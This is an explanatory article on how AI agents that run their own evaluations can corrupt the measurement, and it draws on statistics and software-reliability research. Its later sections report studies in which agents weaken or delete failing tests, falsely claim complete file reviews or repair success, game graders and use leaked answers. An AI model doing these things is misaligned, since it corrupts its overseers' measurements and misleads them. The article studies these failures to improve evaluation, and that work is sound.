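# Evaluations run by the system under test: how shared failures between evaluator and subject undermine measurement

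## What it means for a system to run its own evaluation

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input and scores what it does in response. Developers, governments and independent testers rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is good enough or safe enough to release. Normally a person or a separate program operates the test. In a self-run evaluation, the system under test carries out at least one step of its own measurement, such as starting the tests, keeping the log or marking the answers. This became practical with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and able to take many actions in a row without a person prompting each one. A fault in the system can then also be a fault in the measurement, and the score may still look fine.

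### A memory test that an agent gives itself

A hypothetical assistant agent keeps one person's calendar, answers routine mail and is supposed to remember what that person told it weeks ago. To measure how good its memory is, its developer tells it several hundred facts over a month, such as the new time of a dental appointment, and puts a matching question for each fact in a file. The agent has a standing instruction to take the next question twenty times a day, between other jobs, answer it from memory and log the answer. On Sundays a short script compares the log with an answer key and computes the share of logged answers that are right.

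Now suppose the memory is faulty. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the agent's history grows too long, software replaces the older part with a summary. On busy days the summary omits some of the facts, and on some of those days it also omits the instruction to run the probes. The agent then launches eleven probes, or none, on the days when it would have answered worst, so the Sunday score overstates how well the memory works.

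The *subject* is the model or agent whose behaviour someone wants to measure, here the assistant. The *instrument* is everything that turns this behaviour into a recorded result: tests, software, graders and whoever operates them. A *probe* is one test item that reveals a particular behaviour. A *harness* is the software that runs probes, collects the outputs and passes them to a grader. A *grader* is the program, person or model that turns an output into a verdict or score.

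Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses similar vocabulary, calling a test item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". It also separates the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act. In the example, the two harnesses have partly merged because the assistant, rather than outside software, decides when a probe starts. The assistant is therefore both the subject and part of the instrument. The bad summary is a *shared failure mode*, a single cause that makes the subject misbehave and also makes the instrument miss the misbehavior.

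People accept self-run evaluation because it is cheaper than paying a tester or building a second system. The agent is also already in place and has the access to files and conversations that an outside tester would have to obtain.

### Six steps, and who holds them

Published guidance divides an evaluation into the tester's tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide called *Best Practice* (2026) that covers defining an objective, choosing evaluations, designing the protocol, and writing, running and debugging the code. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced draft voluntary guidelines in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has three broader stages, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and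 analysing and reporting the results. For a self-run evaluation, it helps to divide the process at the points where the subject could take over from the tester.

An evaluation has six steps. Someone writes the probe. A person or program launches it at a particular moment. The probe runs in an environment, meaning the files, tools, accounts and settings within the subject's reach. Something records what the subject did. A grader turns the record into a verdict. Finally, someone interprets the verdicts, which includes deciding which of them count and what the total means for the system's use.

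| Step | What it means for the subject to hold it | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the probe | The subject composes the questions or picks the cases to test | The assistant has lost a fact, so it writes no question about it |
| Launching | The subject decides when a probe starts, and in effect whether it starts | The assistant loses the standing instruction on a busy day and runs nothing |
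| Environment | The subject can read or change the files, tools and settings around the test | While clearing disk space, the assistant deletes part of the question file |
| Recording | The subject writes the log that everyone else works from | The assistant fills in the log in the evening and leaves out answers it no longer has |
| Grading | The subject decides whether an output is right | The assistant accepts "Tuesday" as complete because it has also lost the hour |
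| Interpreting | The subject decides which results count and writes the summary | The assistant puts a bad week down to a logging problem and reports the rest |

In the original example, the assistant launches and records the evaluation. The developer wrote the questions, a script grades the answers, and the developer reads the result. The log and the question file are on a computer the assistant can write to, so it also controls part of the environment, though nobody intended this.

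How much damage a fault does depends a good deal on the step where it occurs. If the assistant grades badly, the answers are still in the log, and anyone with the key can regrade them. If it never launches a probe, there is no answer to regrade. Badly chosen questions fall between these cases, because a person can spot the gap, but only with an independent list of what the assistant ought to know. Tests that a system writes for itself can mislead in this way. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that revise themselves, reports work by Guo and colleagues in which a system's results on its own tests could stay favourable while its performance on sealed tests it could not see got worse.

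### Self-report, self-grading and self-execution

Three practices tend to go under the name of a system "evaluating itself", and they go wrong differently.

In self-report, the subject describes its own behaviour. If a developer asks an assistant how reliable its memory is and it replies that it rarely forgets anything, the developer has not measured its reliability. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends its session by saying it has booked the flight. Whether it did depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Reports about memory can be wrong even when the memory store is intact. In the forum post *my system denied having memories even though they were*, a developer reviewed 88 calls in which the system had stored memories available and found one where it denied having them. One in 88 is a low rate, and the developer could not explain the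 case, so it shows little more than that such errors can happen.

In self-grading, the subject produces an output under test conditions and then scores it. The output is real behaviour, so testers can check whether the score fits it. A standard check, recommended by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For example, a developer could pull fifty answers from the log, mark them by hand and see how often the assistant's marks agree.

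That check does not help with self-execution, where the subject operates the test. The grader in the memory example is sound, a script with an answer key, but the result is still wrong because of what never reached the script. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) distinguish the operation of a test from its content. They study coding agents that write both software and the tests for it. Among other things, they require "managerial independence", meaning that the process that builds the software must not start, configure or stop the process that checks it. The assistant in the memory example operates its own test, so it fails this requirement twenty times a day.

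A self-run test can also contain a self-report, as when the assistant ends each day's log with the line "20 of 20 probes completed". A reader who trusts that line because the answers above it are genuine has mistaken a self-report for a test result.

### Why the problem needs no bad intent

The assistant in the example forgets, meaning only that it had an instruction and did not act on it. It deceives nobody, whereas much discussion of unreliable AI evaluation concerns models that deceive their testers.

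Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right time later, which they distinguish from recalling facts. The assistant's probes test recall, but the assistant needs prospective memory to launch them. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) measured prospective memory in language-model agents over a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent had to continue an ordinary activity and decide whether any earlier task was due. The main score, F1, penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. The models averaged 65.1% in the best set-up, where GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%.

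The agent did worse on tasks that it learned of on one day and had to perform on a later one, and no set-up got above a 50% hit rate. The week contains only seven such tasks, so that figure is 28 hits in 56 attempts across the eight models.

Liu and Gabriel tried the obvious fix of giving the agent a to-do list. The list raised the average score from 60.0% to 62.8%, but hits on the cross-day tasks fell from 25 to 21 out of 56, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. Automatic nudges every thirty minutes did no better on those tasks, and they raised the number of actions taken at the wrong time from 199 to 489. Newer models may well do better, and a daily routine may be easier to keep up than a one-off errand. Still, a developer has no good reason to assume that the agent will send the twenty probes because it has a note about them.

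The notation in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) defines separate conditions for an intention that is pending, ready to act on, or already acted on by the agent. The paper also borrows from psychology the finding that retrieving an intention does not guarantee executing it. A developer who checks that "run twenty probes" is still in the assistant's notes has confirmed only that the intention is pending.

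Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found the same weakness within single answers. Mittal gave three models a formatting instruction together with other work. The model o4-mini followed the instruction 86.1% of the time in the original prompt, but 66.7% of the time when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. Compliance fell most for instructions to do something at the end of the answer. For one instruction of this type, it fell by 50 percentage points in one model, though on only six items. Compliance held up well for instructions that apply throughout the answer, such as never using a comma. A memory probe resembles the end-of-answer instructions because the model has to remember to do something later, after plenty of other work.

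In Mittal's experiment, a prominent instruction and a closing reminder brought compliance back to between 90 and 100%. Part of that gain may have come from giving the model less to do, since the reminder prompts seem to have dropped the original writing task. Even if the instruction and reminder explain the whole gain, they help the assistant only if something reliable sends the reminder. If an outside clock sends it, the developer has taken back part of the launching step.

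None of this shows that the two kinds of memory fail together. Liu and Gabriel score delayed actions, not recall of facts, so an agent could in principle miss half of those actions and still remember every fact. Its log would then be short for reasons unrelated to its answers. A shared failure needs a common cause, and a lossy summary is a plausible one because it can drop facts and instructions from the same stretch of text.

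A system that misreads its task can pass its own evaluation even if it forgets nothing. Sion and April describe how this happens in software. An agent interprets a specification, then writes both the program and its tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and tests match each other but not the specification. Suppose the assistant wrote its own test questions and took "remember my travel plans" to cover flights but not hotels. It would store the flights, test itself only on flights and score full marks.

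An agent can be overconfident even without misreading the specification. Sion and April point out that it can implement the specification correctly and still test only what it happened to think of. They found this failure in their own study, in which they planted 46 faults in three small services to see which tests would catch them. The agents' programs had been correct, but the agents' own tests missed subtle interactions, and a second agent working without the first one's context caught more of the faults. The shared misreading did not appear, so the case for it still rests more on argument than on their data.

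Pressure to pass can also distort results without any plan to cheat. If an agent's work loop ends as soon as the visible tests pass, any program that passes them will end it, including one that does not meet the specification. A subject that interferes deliberately might skip the probes it expects to fail or alter the log afterwards. This is a harder case because the subject can choose which results go missing and hide what it did. But a developer who looks only for signs of intent, such as a plan to cheat in the assistant's written reasoning, will miss failures caused by forgetting.

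### Evaluation awareness and leaked answers

Evaluation awareness, in which a subject behaves differently because it recognises a test, is one of two better-known problems that can look like a failure shared by evaluator and subject. An outside tester could send the assistant all twenty questions on time, keep a flawless log, and still measure a more careful assistant than the user gets on an ordinary afternoon. The log would be correct, but the test would have changed the behaviour it recorded. Awareness is hard to avoid when an agent runs its own evaluation, since the agent launches the probes itself. Shared failure still needs different remedies from awareness, because disguising the questions would not restore a lost instruction and an outside clock would not stop the assistant from recognising a test.

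A subject can sometimes find leaked answers during a test, and CAISI found several such cases in the logs of its own agent evaluations. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges that require the solver to recover a secret string, GPT-5 solved tasks by finding solutions online in three instances, and o3 did so once. In another case, the testers had accidentally left a solution string in a configuration file that agents could open. CAISI distinguishes these leaks from contamination of training data, where the model has already learned from the benchmark before the test. It also distinguishes them from gaming the grader. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to exploit a particular flaw in a server, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, which was all that the scoring program checked.

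CAISI, an outside operator, ran all of those tests and kept the transcripts, so it could later search them with a model-based tool and have people confirm each successful case. A self-run evaluation can also leak answers, and more easily if the subject holds the test environment. The assistant would only need to come across the answer key while searching a folder for other reasons.

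## Why a shared failure does not show in the score

Suppose an engineer measures how much a steel rod lengthens on a hot day, using a steel ruler lying beside it. According to Quality Magazine, the change in length equals the original length times the material's coefficient of expansion times the change in temperature. Steel's coefficient is about 11.5 millionths per degree Celsius, so a one-metre rod grows by roughly 0.115 millimetres when it warms by ten degrees. But the ruler's markings spread apart in the same proportion, so the engineer still reads one metre.

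To a close approximation, the engineer sees only the difference between the two metals. For each metre of rod,

apparent expansion = (a_rod − a_ruler) × temperature change

where each *a* is a coefficient of expansion. When the metals match, the bracket is zero, however hot the day. An aluminium ruler expands about twice as much as steel, so with that ruler the rod would seem to shrink by about 0.115 millimetres. This reading is wrong too, but at least it moves, and an engineer who knows the temperature and both coefficients can correct it.

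Machinists often prefer matching metals because they want a part's length at a standard temperature, and the cancellation saves them a correction. Under NIST's *Annex B* (2019), a set of requirements for calibration laboratories from the US standards institute, a laboratory that compares objects of different materials must measure temperature more accurately or adjust its stated uncertainty. But when someone wants to measure the expansion itself, the cancellation removes it from the reading.

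Suppose a developer tracks the memory of a calendar assistant that launches its own test probes. If the assistant recalls less on busy days and also launches fewer probes on those days, a flat line on the developer's chart is about equally consistent with a healthy memory and a failing one. A partial offset can also hide most of a failure. If the change in probing cancels nine tenths of a 20-point drop in recall, the chart shows a drop of only 2 points. The developer can't correct for this because no handbook lists the assistant's tendency to lose instructions.

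### How many failures go unseen

Metal expands continuously, but a probe either passes or fails, so the cancellation needs a different formula here. Let *f* be the share of cases on which the subject fails. Let *m* be the share of cases on which the instrument would miss a failure, for example because the grader would accept a wrong answer. A failure goes undetected when the subject fails on a case where the instrument would miss it.

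If the two events are unrelated, they coincide at the rate *f·m*. If they coincide more often than that, the surplus is their covariance. The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and an event that happens with probability *f* has a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)). Rearranging gives

undetected-failure rate = f·m + r·√(f(1−f)m(1−m))

Take a subject that fails on 10% of cases and an instrument that would miss 10% of failures. The square root comes to 0.09.

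| Correlation r | Undetected failures (share of all cases) | Failures the tester sees (share of all cases) | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 6.75% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The subject's overall error rate is the same in every row, and so is the instrument's. The third column assumes that the instrument never marks a correct answer wrong. Only the overlap between their errors changes, and the score improves as the overlap grows. At r = 0.5, the tester reports half the failure rate that an unrelated instrument of the same quality would find.

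Developers often check an instrument by planting known errors, called seeded faults, and counting how many it catches. This check does not reveal the shared failure if they scatter the faults at random, because the faults do not fall where the subject tends to fail. The instrument catches about 90% of these faults in every row of the table, but at r = 0.5 it catches only 45% of the subject's own errors.

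A given value of *r* also means different things at different failure rates. If the subject fails on only 2% of cases and *m* is still 10%, *r* cannot exceed about 0.43, and at that value every failure escapes. The formula is exact for the cases it describes, but the same subject and instrument may have a different *r* on hard questions than on easy ones. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single coefficient could capture joint failures whose probability varies from input to input.

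### When the missing probes are the bad ones

The assistant is meant to run twenty probes a day, or 1,000 over fifty days. Suppose 200 of these fall on days when a bad summary has damaged its memory, and 800 on days when its memory is sound. For simplicity, assume that every probe it runs with damaged memory fails and every probe it runs with sound memory passes. The bad summary also tends to remove the instruction to run the probes.

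| State | Scheduled | Never run | Run | Logged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 failures |
| Sound | 800 | 40 | 760 | 760 passes |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 40 failures in 800 |

The log shows a failure rate of 5%, but the true rate is 20%. Whether a result is missing depends partly on what it would have shown, which statisticians call informative missingness. A symptom diary has the same problem when patients fill it in mainly on their good days. Applying the correlation formula again, with *f* and *m* both at 0.2 and *r* at 0.75, shows that 16% of all scheduled probes are failures missing from the log.

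Losing 200 probes would not by itself distort the score. If the assistant had skipped 200 at random, it would have lost about 40 from the faulty days and 160 from the sound ones. That would have left about 160 failures in 800 probes, or 20%.

Running more probes does not correct the error either. With 800 results, the usual 95% interval around the logged rate runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%. With 80,000 logged results and the same pattern of gaps, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.85% to 5.15%, and the developer would be much more certain of a rate that is still wrong.

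The developer should calculate the failure rate twice, counting the missing probes first as passes and then as failures. If all 200 would have passed, there were 40 failures in 1,000 probes, or 4%, and if all 200 would have failed, there were 240, or 24%. The true rate lies between 4% and 24%, whatever the reason for the gaps. The width of that range equals the share of probes that are missing, so the developer can narrow it only by losing fewer probes or by learning something about why they were lost.

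Even these bounds depend on knowing that 1,000 probes were due, which the developer can't learn from a log of 800 answers. Here the developer can calculate the total by multiplying twenty by fifty, but if an agent decides for itself when a test is needed, there is no such total to calculate. The developer also can't recover the missing results by running the 200 probes later, because the assistant would answer them in whatever state it was in by then. Recovering them would require a saved copy of the assistant's state from each bad day.

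### What a reported pass is worth

Skipped probes are also evidence of a fault. In the example, the assistant skipped 80% of its probes in the faulty state and 5% in the sound state, so a skipped probe is sixteen times as likely in the faulty state. This figure is called a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. The odds of a faulty state were 1 to 4 before the skipped probe, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 4 to 1. This agrees with the table, where 160 of the 200 skipped probes belong to the faulty days. A developer who deletes the blank rows before computing the score loses this information.

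Now suppose that the assistant also judges its own memory each evening and writes either "passed" or "failed". On days when its memory works properly, it writes "passed" 99.9% of the time. On faulty days it still writes "passed" 95% of the time, because it has lost many of the details it would need to notice its mistakes. If one day in five is faulty, a developer who reads "passed" should lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to 19.2%. A developer who reads "failed" should raise it to about 93%, because "failed" is fifty times as likely on a faulty day (5% against 0.1%).

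If the assistant wrote "passed" equally often in both states, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would carry no information. If "failed" were the only other possible report, it would also be equally common in both states and carry no information. A failure can be informative when a pass is worthless only if there is a third possible outcome, such as a blank. With only two possible reports, a pass can be nearly worthless while a failure is strong evidence, but only if the assistant rarely raises false alarms.

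Thirty passes in a row are stronger evidence than one if a faulty assistant has a fresh chance of noticing its error each evening. But if it misses the same error every evening for the same reason, the passes after the first add no evidence.

### Separately written programs that fail together

An agent that checks its own work might bring the same fault to both the work and the check. The obvious remedy is to have a separately built system do the checking. Software engineers tested a version of this idea in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method works well if independently written programs also fail independently. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun trying it again now that language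 models have made extra versions easy to produce.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared every result with that of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million cases.

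Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 inputs with multiple failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

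The students had made the same mistakes independently. The specification called for comparing two angles, but four students compared their cosines, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Using students from two universities did not help much. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all the same inputs.

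This matters for evaluation because some engineers had proposed using agreement between two programs as the test. They would run both on many inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the two matched, which saves working out the right answers. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had done this and so could not have found common errors, at least where both programs gave the same wrong output. Their own design avoids the problem only to the extent that the 28th program is correct. They acknowledge that they would have missed a fault shared by all 28, and add that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

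The experiment covers one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming can still improve reliability, though by less than the independence model predicts. Advocates of N-version programming objected to the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the two had done. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

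### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how independent work could lead to joint failure. Imagine every programmer who might take on the job, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If someone picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

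If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability exceeds this by the variance of difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a program fails on it. Programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect of a shared condition with two coins. Under one condition each coin gives tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6, and the conditions are equally common. Each coin gives tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 26%, because the condition affects both coins even though neither coin affects the other.

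An excess of one percentage point is small, but the effect is far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In an invented case that they considered reasonable, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and up to a tenth of programs fail on each of the rest. A vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, while the independence model predicts a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, not the five that the independence model predicts.

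How much difficulty varies between inputs seems to depend on the task. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini (2014) had data on about 3,000 first attempts at a fairly simple programming problem. Difficulty was nearly uniform, with 23% of the programs failing on the hardest input and 10% on the easiest. By their worst-case formula, two such programs would fail together at most about 17% more often than if their failures were independent. At the opposite extreme, every program fails on the same inputs and succeeds on the rest, so a second program adds nothing.

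The same reasoning applies when one party does the task and the other checks it. One difficulty curve describes where the subject tends to fail, and another describes where the evaluator tends to miss failures. The covariance of the two curves is the amount by which undetected failures exceed what independence predicts. Bishop and Strigini report a result by Littlewood and Miller showing that if the curves differ enough, joint failures can be *rarer* than independence predicts. A developer therefore gains most from an evaluator that reliably catches failures where the subject is most prone to them, even if it has many faults elsewhere.

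An agent that runs its own tests is in a worse position than the students were. The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that two programs fail independently on any given input. That assumption also fails when a bad summary removes both a fact and the instruction to test for it, so the agent can get even an easy question wrong and not test for the error.

### Asking the same judge again

A developer who distrusts a grader's verdict may run the grader five times and take the majority verdict. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical account of what the extra verdicts can add. Two inputs belong to the same cell if the judge cannot distinguish them, and the cells form the judge's partition of all possible inputs. Anything the judge computes from what it perceives, including its verdict, must be the same for every input in a cell.

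In Mahran's worked example, each solution to a problem has valid or flawed reasoning and ends in a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge whose rubric covers only the final digit sorts them into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A longer rubric about the final digit would not separate the two. A second judge that reads only the reasoning sorts the solutions into just two cells, but together the two judges can distinguish all twenty.

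Mahran proves that another judge adds distinctions exactly when it separates some pair of inputs that no existing judge separates. Sampling the same judge again never does this, because it groups the inputs in the same way. A different judge may also add little if its mistakes resemble the first one's. According to work that Mahran cites, the mistakes of capable models are increasingly similar.

The rule concerns only distinctions. Mahran says that whatever repeated samples contribute comes from averaging their votes, which the proposition does not model. Voting can help. If a judge's verdict varies between samples and is wrong 30% of the time on a certain answer, a majority of five independent samples is wrong about 16% of the time. But on an answer where a single sample is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee likewise found that adding programs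 makes the vote worse on inputs where more than half of them fail. Voting makes a judge's usual verdict more consistent, so if the judge cannot tell a flawed solution from a valid one and usually accepts both, a majority of five will accept the flawed one more often than a single sample would.

Self-report does no better, because another of Mahran's results shows that an agent that cannot tell two inputs apart will describe them identically, so its report cannot reveal that they differ. The passes from a judge that misses distinctions its task requires also look just like those of an adequate judge, so they do not reveal the problem either.

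On this account, a source of information that the subject cannot influence does help. If the tester checks all the records against each other, a subject that controls one of them can hide only what every other record misses. If the assistant writes "20 of 20 probes completed", an outside count of eleven answers contradicts it. These theorems assume an idealised judge that can either always tell two inputs apart or never can. Real models distinguish some inputs only faintly or only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open how far the results apply to them.

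### A consistency check with a measured miss rate

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how often one such check passed wrong work. The check applies to a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its answer. Hegde used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023, on 1,319 school-level arithmetic questions, without a second model as judge.

The check turns the trace's arithmetic into a small program, changes one number in the question and runs the program to predict the new answer. It then asks the same model the changed question. If the model's answer matches the prediction, the check supports the trace. Otherwise, the check refutes it. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the result by $2 to get $82, when the right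 answer is $18. With the price raised to $5, the program from this trace predicts $205. The model answered $450, when the right answer was $45, so the check correctly refuted the trace.

The subject here supplies both sides of the comparison. In 95 cases, it repeated the same wrong method on the changed question, so its answer matched the prediction and the check supported a wrong trace.

Whether 95 is a large number depends on the denominator. Of the 1,319 questions, 937 contained a number that the procedure could safely change, and the model's first trace was readable for 847 of those. Hegde's detection results cover only these 847 traces, of which 579 were wrong and 268 were right. The check supported 241 of the 847.

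| Calculation | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 579 wrong traces | 16.4% | How often a wrong trace gets through |
| 95 of 241 supported traces | 39.4% | How often the check's support is mistaken |
| 95 of 847 tested traces | 11.2% | The undetected-failure rate, as in the correlation formula |

Support is right about 61% of the time, because wrong traces were more than twice as common as right ones to begin with. A reader who sees only the 16.4% might think it is right about 84% of the time.

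The check supported 54.5% of the correct traces and 16.4% of the wrong ones, so its support does carry information, with a likelihood ratio of 3.32. Refutation was weaker evidence, with a ratio of 1.84, because the check refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces but also 45.5% of the correct ones. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure here, the opposite of the pattern in the assistant's evening reports. Hegde explains that the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly, so the check often refuted a correct trace because the model's answer to the changed question was wrong.

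The check did catch many errors that inspecting the trace alone could not. In two thirds of the model's failures, every equation was true, usually because the model had chosen a wrong plan or misread the question and then calculated correctly. A detector Hegde built to find internal flaws flagged 12% of the wrong-plan traces and 18.3% of the correct ones, so for that kind of error a flag was slight evidence that the trace was right.

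The 16.4% is low partly because the model was so unreliable. It rarely repeated a mistake consistently, and the check caught its errors through that inconsistency. Hegde expects that a stronger model would draw fewer false refutations but has not measured this, and warns that a model with more systematic errors would leave the check less inconsistency to detect. Current models are much stronger than this one. If their remaining errors are also more consistent, a larger share of those errors would go undetected.

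## When the agent runs the probes and reports the results

When an agent runs its own tests, the developer usually sees a log and a short closing report. Some faults leave a trace in the log that the developer can find later, but others leave a log that looks just like one from a sound test.

### Tests built on the agent's own assumptions

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write both programs that play Atari games and the tests for judging them. Each model revised both over ten rounds. The harness recorded the score from the model's own tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second score from hidden games. These ran under slightly different conditions; for example, the game sometimes repeated the previous move.

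Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games, 35 in total. All 35 had a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random moves would. GPT-5.5's programs got a perfect score on its own tests in every game, but its Pong program lost every point, for a score of −21, and its Seaquest program scored 0, where random play averages about 68.

Some programs never learned to play, and some that did later lost the skill. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program for Breakout reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Close to 100% of its self-tests passed throughout. The log from such a run shows every probe answered and nearly every answer marked correct. A developer can find the fault only by comparing the probes with something the agent did not write.

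Some of this gap comes from the changed conditions in the hidden games, which the models had no way to test for, so not all of the 15 failures are cases of a program and its tests sharing a mistake. This is only a minor caveat, because a deployed system also meets conditions its tests left out.

Stricter self-testing did not help much. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that tests could only become harder and, separately, another that each new program had to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, each rule left four of six models with a worse final program than no rule did, although results varied widely between the three runs per model. A hidden comparison of the old and new programs, after which the model learned only whether the harness had accepted its change, worked better. Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0 with this method.

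In a smaller experiment that gave every method the same number of attempts, the advantage shrank. The hidden comparison averaged 15.4 points, against 7.7 with no safeguard. A gate that relied on the model's own tests, but restored the previous program after a rejection, averaged 13.9. Much of the benefit in that experiment therefore seems to come from being able to restore the previous program.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on what any gate can do with evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Let *d* be the largest difference in probability that harmless and harmful changes give to any observable result. Then

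α + β ≥ 1 − d

If *d* is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so one of them is at least 40%. The value of *d* for a real agent has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the inequality.

Coding agents also pass their own checks and then fail. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that, across ten models, 59% of failed requests came after a clean local test run. A separate sample contained 184 failures in which the last test run passed and the agent claimed success. The passing run was the repository's test suite in 93 of these and the agent's own script or a selection of tests in the other 91, so the agent's poor choice of tests probably explains at most about half of them.

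A log showing many test runs is weak evidence that the agent solved the issue. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents ran their newly written tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. Harder issues presumably take more attempts, so the difference doesn't mean that testing does harm.

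### Probes that never run, or run in an easier form

Skipped probes can bias a score, as the calculation with 1,000 scheduled probes showed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents skip part of a job and whether they report it.

Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report what the review had covered. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit. They then checked the recorded tool calls, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. The models still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

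| Final report in the 774 incomplete runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents that had touched every file missed 32.4% of the faults seeded in the review files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files remained unchecked. A developer usually can't identify the skipped files from the final report alone, but can find them by comparing the file list with the tool calls, which record the files the agent opened.

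These rates probably overstate the problem in routine work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent tasks.

An agent can also remove the gap by deleting the probe. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) examines 300 reports from a system that writes, runs and repairs tests for the screens of a business application. In one suite of two tests, the system could not get one test to pass and deleted it on the seventh retry. The next report listed the suite as completed, with a 100% pass rate.

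In another suite, a test required a value to equal 5. After several failed repairs, the system changed the test to accept almost any value that was not zero or empty, so 3 or 500 would now pass. The log records that a test with the right name ran on time and passed. A reader can find the change only by comparing the test file with an earlier copy. Lee counts seven of ten suites as repaired, or five if these two are excluded. Lee was the only person who labelled the cases, and they all come from one application.

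A different fault in the same system was much easier to see. For 113 reports in a row, the system planned plausible tests but failed to produce any code to run. Someone who only counted the reports would have thought the system was active, but the reports contained error messages and no test results.

Agents with permission to edit tests do not always weaken them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as the task required. None added a marker to skip a test, and no agent's version of the tests passed when the original tests failed.

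### Stopping at the first good sign

In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent had to repair a database. On the ordinary version of the task, the agent fixed the fault in all 17 runs and reported this correctly. In a modified version, an outside process that the agent could not reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent still reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and reported failure in the other six.

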